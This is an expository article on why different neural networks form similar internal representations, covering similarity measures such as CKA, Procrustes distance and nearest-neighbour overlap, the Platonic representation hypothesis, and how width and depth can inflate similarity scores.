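# Why different neural networks form similar internal representations: from observing convergence to explaining it

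## What is meant by convergence between neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, which a computer tunes on examples until the function performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Two networks can start from different random values, have different designs and learn from different examples, and still show similar patterns of internal activity when they receive the same input. Researchers call this convergence, although in optimisation the word describes a single training run that settles down. Some researchers also claim that networks grow more alike as they become larger or more capable. The best-known version of this claim is the Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024, according to which networks are approaching one shared representation of the world behind their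 data.

### Networks, layers and training

A neural network is made of neurons, or units. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work at the same stage form a layer, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. A layer's activations for a given input, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. This vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that within one language model, the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

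The vectors that two networks produce for the same input can't be compared directly, because the fortieth neuron in one has no particular relation to the fortieth neuron in the other, and the layers may differ in size. Researchers therefore use a similarity measure, a formula that turns both networks' vectors for the same set of inputs into one score. The score often depends on whether inputs with similar vectors in one network also have similar vectors in the other.

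Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. The computer runs the network on some examples and calculates a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out whether increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many thousands of times. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides any such system into four parts: the architecture, the data, the task (the loss that training lowers) and the learning rule, which includes the starting values. Any of these parts that two networks share could have made them alike.

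### Four architecture families

An architecture is the design of a network's computation. The four families of architecture that recur in the literature differ in how they pass information between parts of an input.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, apply the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in a picture. Many successful networks have first-layer filters that cover only 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels, as Chowers and Weiss (2022) note in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* Each layer covers a wider area of the picture than the one before, so only later layers combine information from distant parts.

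Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time. Each new item updates a hidden state, a vector that summarises the sequence so far, and the network predicts from that vector alone. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. It adds gates, learned controls on what the hidden state discards, adds and passes on. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training is hard to spread over many processors because each step must wait for the previous one to finish.

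*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence or convolution. For each position in a text, the network calculates how much weight to give the other positions and takes in a weighted average of their vectors. A word can therefore draw directly on another word a thousand places back. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, because the network compares every pair of positions. Most large language models are Transformers in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

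State-space models go back to the running summary. In the form that *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) uses, the state h and the output y at step t are

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ,

where x is the input and A, B and C are arrays of numbers. The past can affect the output only through h, whose size stays the same however long the text becomes. Unlike the update in an ordinary recurrent network, this one is linear in the state, and a computer can therefore process a whole training sequence in parallel. The model in *Mamba* (2023), now the usual representative of the family, makes the update depend on the current input, so that it can retain one word and let another fade.

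A Mamba model must compress its context into a fixed-size state, while a Transformer can attend to all of it. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats it as an open question whether this difference changes the concepts a model forms. A similarity between a Mamba model and a Transformer is therefore more surprising than one between two Transformers.

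### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests whether a particular piece of information can be read off a representation. For example, to test whether a language model encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural, a researcher feeds in sentences with known answers and records the vectors at one layer. Without changing the model's weights, the researcher then fits a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the information is present in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. Two networks can both pass the same probe while arranging their vectors quite differently in every other respect, so shared success is weak evidence that the representations as a whole are alike.

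Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, that single neurons are often poor units of comparison. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the first one's activity. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximates the original vector by adding up directions from a learned dictionary, one for each nonzero number. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many dictionary entries at once. Researchers call the entries features and label them by looking at the inputs that activate them. To compare two models, they can train an autoencoder on each and look for features that respond to the same inputs. But an autoencoder's random seed or dictionary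 size can produce or hide a match. The method also assumes that a model's concepts correspond to directions in the vector space and that few are active at a time. Simon and colleagues list both among the assumptions that theory still has to make precise and, where necessary, challenge.

### How the claim arose

The oldest example comes from image networks, whose first layers tend to contain blobs of colour and Gabor filters, small striped patches that respond to an edge or a stripe at a certain angle. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that these filters were so familiar that finding anything else in a first layer made people suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings. The filters appeared in networks trained on different collections of photographs and with different objectives, including some that used no labels.

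Yosinski and colleagues also asked how far up a network this generality extends. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves, trained a network on one half, and copied its lower layers into a new network that they trained on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Performance fell noticeably when they copied four or more layers, partly because the upper layers held features specific to the old classes and partly because copying had separated layers that had adjusted to each other.

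A year later, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared networks neuron by neuron. Their four networks shared an architecture, were trained on ImageNet from different random initializations, and reached almost identical accuracies (58.65% to 58.84%). For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. Some units had a nearly perfect counterpart and others had none. The average match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Groups of units often represented the same information in both networks even where the individual units differed.

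Olah and colleagues turned such observations into a general thesis. In *Zoom In*, they made three claims about neural networks, which they labelled speculative. The first is that networks consist of meaningful features. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They supported universality with examples from four image networks, which all had curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They called this evidence anecdotal and pointed out that two different features can correlate closely, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies might.

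These earlier results concern convolutional image networks that are small by current standards. The claim has since broadened. Simon and colleagues cite reports of similar representations in networks with different random starts, widths, architectures, datasets and training objectives, and even between vision and language models. They add that the range and extent of the effect are not fully known.

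### Different in what respect

Networks described as different may differ in very little. The table sets out the usual kinds of difference and what each leaves in common.

| What differs | Example | What the networks may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The four networks of Li and colleagues | Architecture, size, data, task |
| Size | Image networks with wider or narrower first layers, in Chowers and Weiss | Design, data, task |
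| Model family (a series of models built to one recipe) | Language models from two companies | Often the Transformer design and much of the training text |
| Architecture | A Transformer and a Mamba model | Data, task, learning rule |
| Training data | Networks trained on objects or on scenes, in Olah and colleagues | Photographs as input, convolutional design |
| Modality (the type of data) | An image network and a language model | The things that pictures and texts are about |

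Only some reports of convergence compare different architectures, and those architectures may be closely related. Olah and colleagues describe their curve detectors as recurring across architectures, meaning AlexNet, Inception, VGG and ResNet. These differ in depth and in how their layers connect, but all four are convolutional, so a match among them is weaker evidence of generality than a match between, say, a convolutional network and a Transformer would be.

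Even deliberate comparisons between architecture families rarely change only the architecture. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares small Transformers, Mamba models and LSTMs on the same two artificial tasks, but the Transformers had roughly 2.7 million adjustable values, the Mamba models 3.8 million and the LSTMs 4.8 million. Published language models may also differ in training data and tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into pieces).

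### A measurement, a fact and a cause

A report of convergence can contain three claims: that someone measured a similarity between networks, that the similarity is a stable property of the networks, and that researchers know its cause. A reader can accept the measurement but doubt that the similarity is stable, or accept that it is stable without knowing what causes it.

How similar two neural networks appear depends on which units are compared. A close match between an edge detector in one image network and an edge detector in another may be weak evidence that the networks as a whole are similar. When Li and colleagues paired first-layer units, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so the best pairs alone would have suggested that the layers were nearly identical. Scores for whole layers can also mislead. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*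 describes work in which similarity scores rose with model size even without any shared structure.

Chowers and Weiss give much better grounds for a stable fact. They measured how strongly the first layer as a whole responds to each of a set of basic patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. For pattern uᵢ and filters w₁ to w_K, the response eᵢ is given by

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

The list of all the eᵢ is the layer's energy profile. The profiles of VGG networks with different random seeds correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 on three image datasets, and those of VGG and ResNet correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. A trained network's profile barely correlated with its profile before training, so the agreement did not come from the random initialization. Trained networks consistently responded most to patterns that were neither very coarse nor very fine.

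This is a narrower finding than that all these networks contain the same edge detectors, because the profile stays the same under any rotation that mixes the filters among themselves. A set of filters that look nothing like edges could therefore have the same profile as a set that look like edges.

Chowers and Weiss found evidence against the idea that networks learn filters for the middle range of detail because these help them recognise objects. The idea is plausible because very fine detail in photographs is often noise and broad shading often comes from the lighting. But deep networks performed about as well as before when their first layer was frozen at random values and only the rest was trained. This result alone could mean that the usual filters are helpful but replaceable. Stronger evidence comes from networks trained on random labels, for which no visual feature should be especially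 useful. These networks had nearly the same profile as those trained on the true labels (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96).

Their own explanation combines the statistics of images with the workings of gradient descent. For a simplified network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions, they derived the profile after t training steps. Leaving out constants and a small term for the random start, it is

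eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the strength of pattern i in the training images and η is the size of each step. Fine detail is weak in photographs, and after a limited number of steps the filters have hardly begun to respond to it. Broad shading is strong, and there the division by λᵢ keeps the response down. The peak falls in between. Labels do not appear in the formula at all, provided that they are uncorrelated with the individual patterns, which Chowers and Weiss found to be roughly true of real datasets.

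The formula matched the profiles of real, nonlinear networks with correlations of about 0.9 or higher, although Chowers and Weiss chose t to fit. They found stronger support in an intervention, regrouping one dataset's images into classes by the strength of a single pattern so that the labels did correlate with it. The profiles for true and random labels then differed, as the theory predicts. At least part of the cause of the energy profile has therefore been identified and tested. Why the filters take the shape of edges is a separate question, which a measure that ignores rotation cannot settle.

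## What it takes for two representations to be the same

Two networks almost never produce identical numbers for the same input, so calling their representations the same means allowing for some differences. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) specify the allowed differences with a set of transformations, such as all rotations. Two representations are equivalent if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. A larger set makes this definition looser. A suitable similarity measure is unaffected by the transformations in the set but sensitive to every other difference.

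The table lists six grades of sameness that recur in the literature, roughly from strict to loose.

| Grade | Two representations are the same if | What this ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron by neuron | reordering one network's neurons gives the other's activations | the numbering of the neurons |
| Rotation | rotating or reflecting one set of vectors gives the other | which neuron carries what |
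| Invertible linear map | a reversible linear map turns one set of vectors into the other | distances and angles as well |
| Nearest neighbours | each input has the same closest inputs in both networks | how far apart inputs are, and where groups of inputs lie |
| Learned dictionary | matching features become active on the same inputs | the directions of the features, and any activity the dictionary fails to rebuild |
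| Algorithm | both networks carry out the same steps | how each network encodes the quantities it works with |

The first three grades are nested, since reordering neurons is a special case of rotation and reflection, which are invertible linear maps. After that the order is only rough. A rotation preserves every distance, and so every nearest neighbour, but a linear map that stretches one direction can change an input's nearest neighbours.

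### What each grade allows one to infer

A neuron-by-neuron match supports claims about single neurons. If a neuron in one language model responds to French text, its counterpart in the other model does too. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looks for such matches, and *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) offers a way to measure them. Whether it is reasonable to require this strict a match depends on where in the network the neurons are. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the activations changes the result, so the individual neurons matter. In a Transformer's residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, no operation singles out individual neurons. Two networks could therefore fail a neuron-by-neuron comparison there because of differences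 that don't affect the computation.

If two representations are the same up to rotation, any conclusion that depends only on distances and angles, such as which inputs form clusters, holds for both. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance, a rotation-based measure defined below, sets upper and lower bounds on how much two suitably normalised representations differ, on average, in what linear probes can decode from them. Because the bounds concern an average, two representations that are close by this measure may still differ on a particular decoding task.

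Two representations related by an invertible linear map are the same in terms of what a linear probe *can* read from them. Let X be the table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for the other network. If Y = XA for an invertible matrix A, a probe with weights v on Y gives the outputs Yv = X(Av), so a probe with weights Av on X gives the same outputs. The next layer of a network could undo A in the same way, so some researchers have argued that a similarity measure should be unaffected by such maps.

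Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. They prove that such a measure gives every representation the same score once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided that the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. Some linear map will then fit any arrangement to any other. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training set has images. They also object that gradient descent is sensitive to the stretching that such a measure ignores, because it learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. These directions are similar in networks with different random seeds, so a measure that disregards their scale ignores something the networks share.

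If two networks agree about nearest neighbours, searching for the pictures most similar to a given one returns the same pictures in both. This agreement doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work equally well on both. Suppose that four tight clusters lie along a line in the order A, B, C, D in one network and A, C, B, D in the other. In both networks, each input's closest neighbours are in its own cluster, but a linear probe, which here is a single threshold, can separate A and B from C and D only in the first.

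Matching features in two models' learned dictionaries are evidence that the models distinguish the same concepts, though the models may arrange these concepts quite differently. Barez and colleagues require that a feature respond to a concept and that its activity also affect the model's behaviour, which co-activation alone can't establish. A failure to match is also hard to interpret. In what Barez and colleagues call feature absorption, a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction, and this may occur in only one of the two dictionaries.

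If two networks share an algorithm, we can predict how both will solve a task and perhaps where both will fail, but we cannot conclude anything about how their vectors are arranged.

### Three measures

Researchers rarely find two representations that are exactly the same, so they measure how similar the representations are. Suppose we pass n inputs through both networks and record the activations in matrices X and Y, with one column per neuron. We then subtract each neuron's mean activation so that every column averages zero.

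Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in the linear form that Kornblith and colleagues mostly use, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The superscript T swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ) over all pairs of inputs i and j. Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two networks' vectors for input i, and the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs with similar vectors in one network also have similar vectors in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating either representation, or multiplying all its entries by the same positive number, leaves CKA unchanged.

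The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best possible rotation:

d(X, Y)² = min_Q ‖Y − XQ‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*.

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, which are the square matrices with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. If one network has fewer neurons, its matrix is padded with columns of zeros. Many researchers first divide X and Y by their Frobenius norms so that overall scale doesn't affect the distance. The squared distance then ranges from 0, for a perfect fit, to 2.

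Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at small neighbourhoods:

m_k(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_k(xᵢ) ∩ S_k(yᵢ)| / k.

S_k(xᵢ) is the set of the k other inputs whose vectors lie closest to xᵢ in the first network, S_k(yᵢ) is the corresponding set in the second, and the bars give the number of inputs in both sets. The order of the neighbours within a set does not matter. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this measure for its main results. To compare image networks, it took 10 neighbours among 1,000 pictures. To compare an image network with a language model, it checked whether a picture's neighbours among the pictures corresponded to its caption's neighbours among the captions.

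The score that unrelated networks would get differs from measure to measure, and no score means much without it.

### A worked example

Suppose one network places cat, dog, car and truck at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. In both, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are car and truck. The overlap is 1 for both k = 1 and k = 2.

The relative distances differ between the two networks. In the first, the gap between dog and car is nine times the gap between cat and dog, and in the second it is only twice as large. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other either. On a line, a linear map can only multiply every position by the same number. Dog is at 1 in both networks, so that number would have to be 1, which would leave car at 10 instead of moving it to 3. Adding a constant doesn't help, because cat is at 0 in both networks and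 the constant would therefore have to be 0.

After subtracting the means, the positions are −5.5, −4.5, 4.5 and 5.5 in the first network and −2, −1, 1 and 2 in the second. The products of matching positions add up to 31, and the squares add up to 101 and 10. This gives

CKA = 31² / (101 × 10) ≈ 0.95.

The squared Procrustes distance is 101 + 10 − 2 × 31 = 49, or about 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 2 after both arrangements are scaled to the same overall size. Both measures indicate near-perfect agreement, although the second network places the animals and the vehicles much closer together relative to the gaps within each pair. The split between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the variation in both networks, so it largely determines the scores. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, is even less strict. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*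 (2026) explains that the method compares only the order in which two representations rank pairs of inputs by dissimilarity. If dissimilarity is measured as distance along the line, the two networks agree perfectly.

CKA can also stay high when nearest-neighbour overlap falls. If cat, dog, wolf and truck are at 0, 1, 3 and 100 in one network and at 0, 2, 3 and 100 in another, CKA exceeds 0.999 because the distant truck outweighs everything else. But the dog's nearest neighbour changes from the cat to the wolf, so the overlap for k = 1 falls to 0.75.

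### Weak and strong universality

The claim that all networks of some kind converge has a weak and a strong version. Barez and colleagues use "weak universality" to mean that networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, though they may encode them differently. They use "strong universality" to mean that the representations themselves approach one shared form. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda made a similar distinction earlier, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), but their strong version also requires the same circuits.

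Two networks that hold the same information in incompatible geometries show why the distinction matters. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of finite groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition. One such task is addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round as hours do on a clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks consistently learn one algorithm. For the clock task, it goes as follows:

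1. Turn each input a into a rotation by the angle 2πfa/113, where f is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Combine the rotations for a and b, which adds their angles.
3. Give each possible answer c the score 2 cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Any frequency from 1 to 56 works, and a network can use several at once. Chughtai and colleagues' most complete evidence for their account comes from one network, which learned to combine the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. Two of the patterns that the algorithm allows explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and keeping only those two reduced the test loss by 70%. But networks trained with different random seeds and settings differed in which patterns they learned, how many, and in what order.

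Two idealised networks for the clock task, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 5, both place the 113 numbers evenly around a circle. In the first, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 112. In the second they are 45 and 68, since five times either number is one step away from a multiple of 113. The neighbours of every other number differ in the same way, so the networks' neighbour overlap for k = 2 is zero. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full circle, so no linear map turns one circle into the other, CKA is also zero, and the squared Procrustes distance takes its maximum value of 2.

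Yet each network gives every number its own place on the circle, so neither loses information, and both carry out the same three steps. The pair therefore satisfies weak universality but completely fails strong universality. In practice, this means a linear probe can separate the numbers up to 56 from the larger ones in the first network, where the smaller numbers fill half the circle, but not in the second, where they are spread all the way round. Trained networks that use several frequencies should give less extreme scores, depending on how many frequencies they share.

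*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) shows a milder form of this mismatch in a larger comparison. It compared recurrent networks of several architectures on three shared tasks and found that their representations clustered by architecture under CKA and a related measure. *When Representations Align* (2024) cites this work to support the view that exact representations may differ between networks while important aspects of their computation are universal.

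Weak universality can therefore hold even when similarity scores are low, and finding that models share an algorithm isn't enough to establish strong universality. Barez and colleagues think the weak claim has better evidence, because researchers have found similar attention patterns, features and circuits in many models. The evidence for the strong claim comes mostly from similarity measures, and recent work has found the results of those measures to be fragile.

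### Whether sameness is only a choice of measure

If the same two networks can score 0.95 on one measure and 1 on another, or share an algorithm and score 0 on everything else, whether their representations are "the same" may seem to depend entirely on the chosen measure. The blog post *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* comes close to this view, arguing that most disagreements between papers in this area are over which level counts as the same rather than over empirical facts.

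The choice of measure can change which representations count as similar. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared copies of BERT, a Transformer language model, that differed only in their random seed. According to projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which looks for correlated directions in two networks, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer of one copy was from any other layer of that same copy. According to centered kernel alignment (CKA), the seventh layers of the two copies were closer to each other than to layers a few steps away in the same copy. Huh and colleagues report that CKA at first showed only a very weak trend towards alignment, even between models of a single modality. They turned to nearest neighbours partly because CKA also counts how two models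 relate unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

The right measure of similarity depends on what someone wants to infer. Someone who wants to search a picture collection with one model in place of another needs both models to give each picture the same nearest neighbours, and can ignore the distance between unrelated things such as oranges and Bill Gates. Someone who wants to move a linear probe from one model to another needs a linear map between their representations, which neighbour overlap doesn't establish. These two people can reach different verdicts on the same pair of networks without contradicting each other.

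Ding and colleagues turn this idea into a test of the measures themselves. They collect representations that differ in, say, depth or random seed, and take the one that performs best on some task as a reference. They then check whether the representations that a measure places further from the reference also differ more from it in performance. In a preliminary experiment, they deleted the least important directions from BERT's last layer until each measure registered a larger change than a new random seed would cause. CKA did so only after they removed 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance registered the change at about 85% (accuracy 70%) and PWCCA at about 55% (accuracy 75%). Two representations can therefore have a high CKA score even when a probe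 can read much less from one than from the other. PWCCA did best here but had exaggerated the effect of the random seed, and Procrustes distance was the most dependable across their tests.

Naming the inference doesn't always identify a suitable measure, because sometimes no available measure supports that inference. Ding and colleagues also tried to predict how differently networks would perform on data unlike their training data, and on one set of models none of the measures did significantly better than chance. Other claims are too broad to single out one inference. The hypothesis that networks are approaching a shared representation of reality, for example, isn't specifically about retrieval or probes, and neighbour overlap can test only part of it.

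The reply is weakest for algorithms, because a computation has no single correct level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two algorithmic descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The definition is relative to a chosen level of detail, because without one it gives absurd results. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 Transformers for each. Four of the procedures sort the list and two count. On their measure of shared interpretation, which runs from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01.

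Whether two ways of sorting are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we want to carry over from one network to the other. We can infer that what we learn about a small model will hold for a large one without specifying how much detail has to hold. The clock networks raise the same difficulty. Chughtai and colleagues count networks that use frequencies 1 and 5 as variants of one algorithm. Sun and Toneva's procedure would probably separate them, because it compares networks by how well a linear map fits one to the other, and it generates variants of a network by altering only the components that don't matter for the task.

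## Separating real convergence from effects of the measurement

Convergence is a claim about the networks themselves, whereas a similarity score describes two tables of numbers and depends on the choice of inputs, layers and formula. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) draws this distinction for science in general. It uses "data" for the records an experiment produces and "phenomena" for the stable features of the world that researchers infer from data and that theories explain. In one of its examples, thermometer readings of lead's melting point vary because they depend partly on the thermometer and the purity of the sample. A theory of metals can explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but not why one reading is a fraction of a degree higher than the next.

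Similarity scores have both random and systematic error. A new sample of inputs moves a score slightly up or down, while the size of the networks can push every score upwards. Averaging over many samples reduces the random error but not the systematic one. The systematic error matters more here, because the best-known claim about convergence is that larger and better networks are more alike.

### The evidence for a trend

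In one of their two main sets of measurements, Huh and colleagues took 78 vision models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets, and grouped them by average performance on a benchmark of visual tasks. They then used photographs of places to measure the neighbour overlap between models in the same group. The overlap was higher among strong models than among weak ones.

The other experiment compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled a vision model's, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, scored higher than the others, though their scores fell after further training on image classification.

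These scores for pictures and captions were low in absolute terms. The highest were about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means a picture and its caption share about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between these scores and 1 is noise or a real difference.

The highest scores, about 0.16, are some 16 times what chance would give. If two networks are unrelated, an input's neighbours in one are a random draw with respect to the other, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Chance scores also vary very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 if each input contributed independently, so luck is not a plausible explanation of an overlap of 0.16.

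### How width raises a score

The null baseline of centered kernel alignment (CKA) is much higher, and it depends on the width of the layers (the number of neurons in each). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains that this happens because CKA also pairs each input with itself. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so in a wide enough layer, the table of dot products between inputs has large entries on its diagonal and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables look alike even if the vectors are pure noise.

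A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose both networks have d neurons and their activations are independent noise with the same variance in every direction. The expected value of ‖XᵀY‖²_F/(n − 1)² is then d²/(n − 1), which does not approach zero when d is comparable to n. Dividing by the corresponding terms for each network alone gives

CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.16 if each had 192 neurons, 0.5 if each had 1,024, and about 0.89 if each had 8,192. These widths are realistic because the models in the paper's replication of Huh and colleagues had between 0.19 and 8 neurons per input.

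Real networks spread their activity less evenly than noise does, so their baseline should be lower than this formula suggests, but it still rises with width. Within two families of image models whose members differ only in width, the score attainable by chance on the same 1,024 pictures correlated at 0.88 with the combined width of the two networks. The problem also affects networks that are partly similar. If the true CKA of two networks is 0.25, the measured value can approach 1 as they become wider while the number of inputs stays the same.

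Neighbour overlap is much less prone to this error because its baseline depends on k and n but not on d. A researcher can keep k at 10 for every comparison, but the architecture determines d.

### How depth raises a score

Researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so many, including Huh and colleagues, compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. But the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one, and this difference grows with depth because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare.

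If the two networks have L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A × L_B pairs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the expected maximum for unrelated networks is at most

μ + Cσ√(ln M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Going from 12 to 48 layers in both networks raises the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304. The square-root term rises from 2.23 to 2.78, or by about a quarter. This is an upper limit on the inflation. Neighbouring layers in a real network resemble each other, so 2,304 pairs give fewer than 2,304 independent chances of a high score.

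Choosing the best pair has only a tiny effect on neighbour overlap. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the best of 2,304 independent chance scores would be around 0.013, still far below 0.16. For CKA, width already raises the baseline, and choosing the best pair raises the score further. Larger models tend to be deeper and wider and to perform better, so a plot of raw CKA against ability can slope upwards even if the better models are no more alike than the worse ones.

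### The permutation test

One way to remove both errors is to measure what the same two networks would score if their inputs did not correspond. The procedure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is as follows:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the picture of a lighthouse may now go with the caption of a frog. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
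3. Calculate every score again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times, and find the threshold c that only 5% of the resulting scores exceed.
5. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c.

Shuffling destroys the correspondence between the two networks but doesn't change either network's width, number of layers or arrangement of vectors. After correction, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 would fall to 0.25, while a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 would fall only to 0.15. If a researcher corrects each pair of layers separately before picking the best, the inflation from depth comes back.

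The paper applied this test to the 204 pairs formed by 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without each input's comparison with itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity (four vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
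| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend largely vanishes for measures that compare the whole arrangement of the inputs, although linear CKA still shows a correlation of 0.45. The trend remains for neighbour overlap. Comparing video models with language models gave the same pattern. The trend rests on far fewer than 204 independent cases, because all 204 pairs come from 29 models and the 12 language models belong to only three families.

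After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The calibrated CKA scores are therefore evidence that language and vision models have some similarity, but not that they become more similar as they improve.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object to the width explanation, arguing that real representations are highly structured, so the behaviour of random matrices may be a poor guide to them. They suggest that wider networks can place the directions for different attributes closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference and makes the networks actually more similar. In the 30 models they examined, the directions in learned dictionaries became more nearly perpendicular as width increased, but the original vectors did not.

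This may well be part of why raw CKA rises with width. But it doesn't undermine the permutation test, because the test doesn't assume that activations are random. It shuffles the real representations and keeps their structure. The shuffled baseline should lack any extra similarity that came from better-separated attributes, so that similarity should remain after calibration.

### Local agreement or agreement without distances

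Based on these results, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. Even among close inputs, networks don't seem to converge on exact distances. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near zero.

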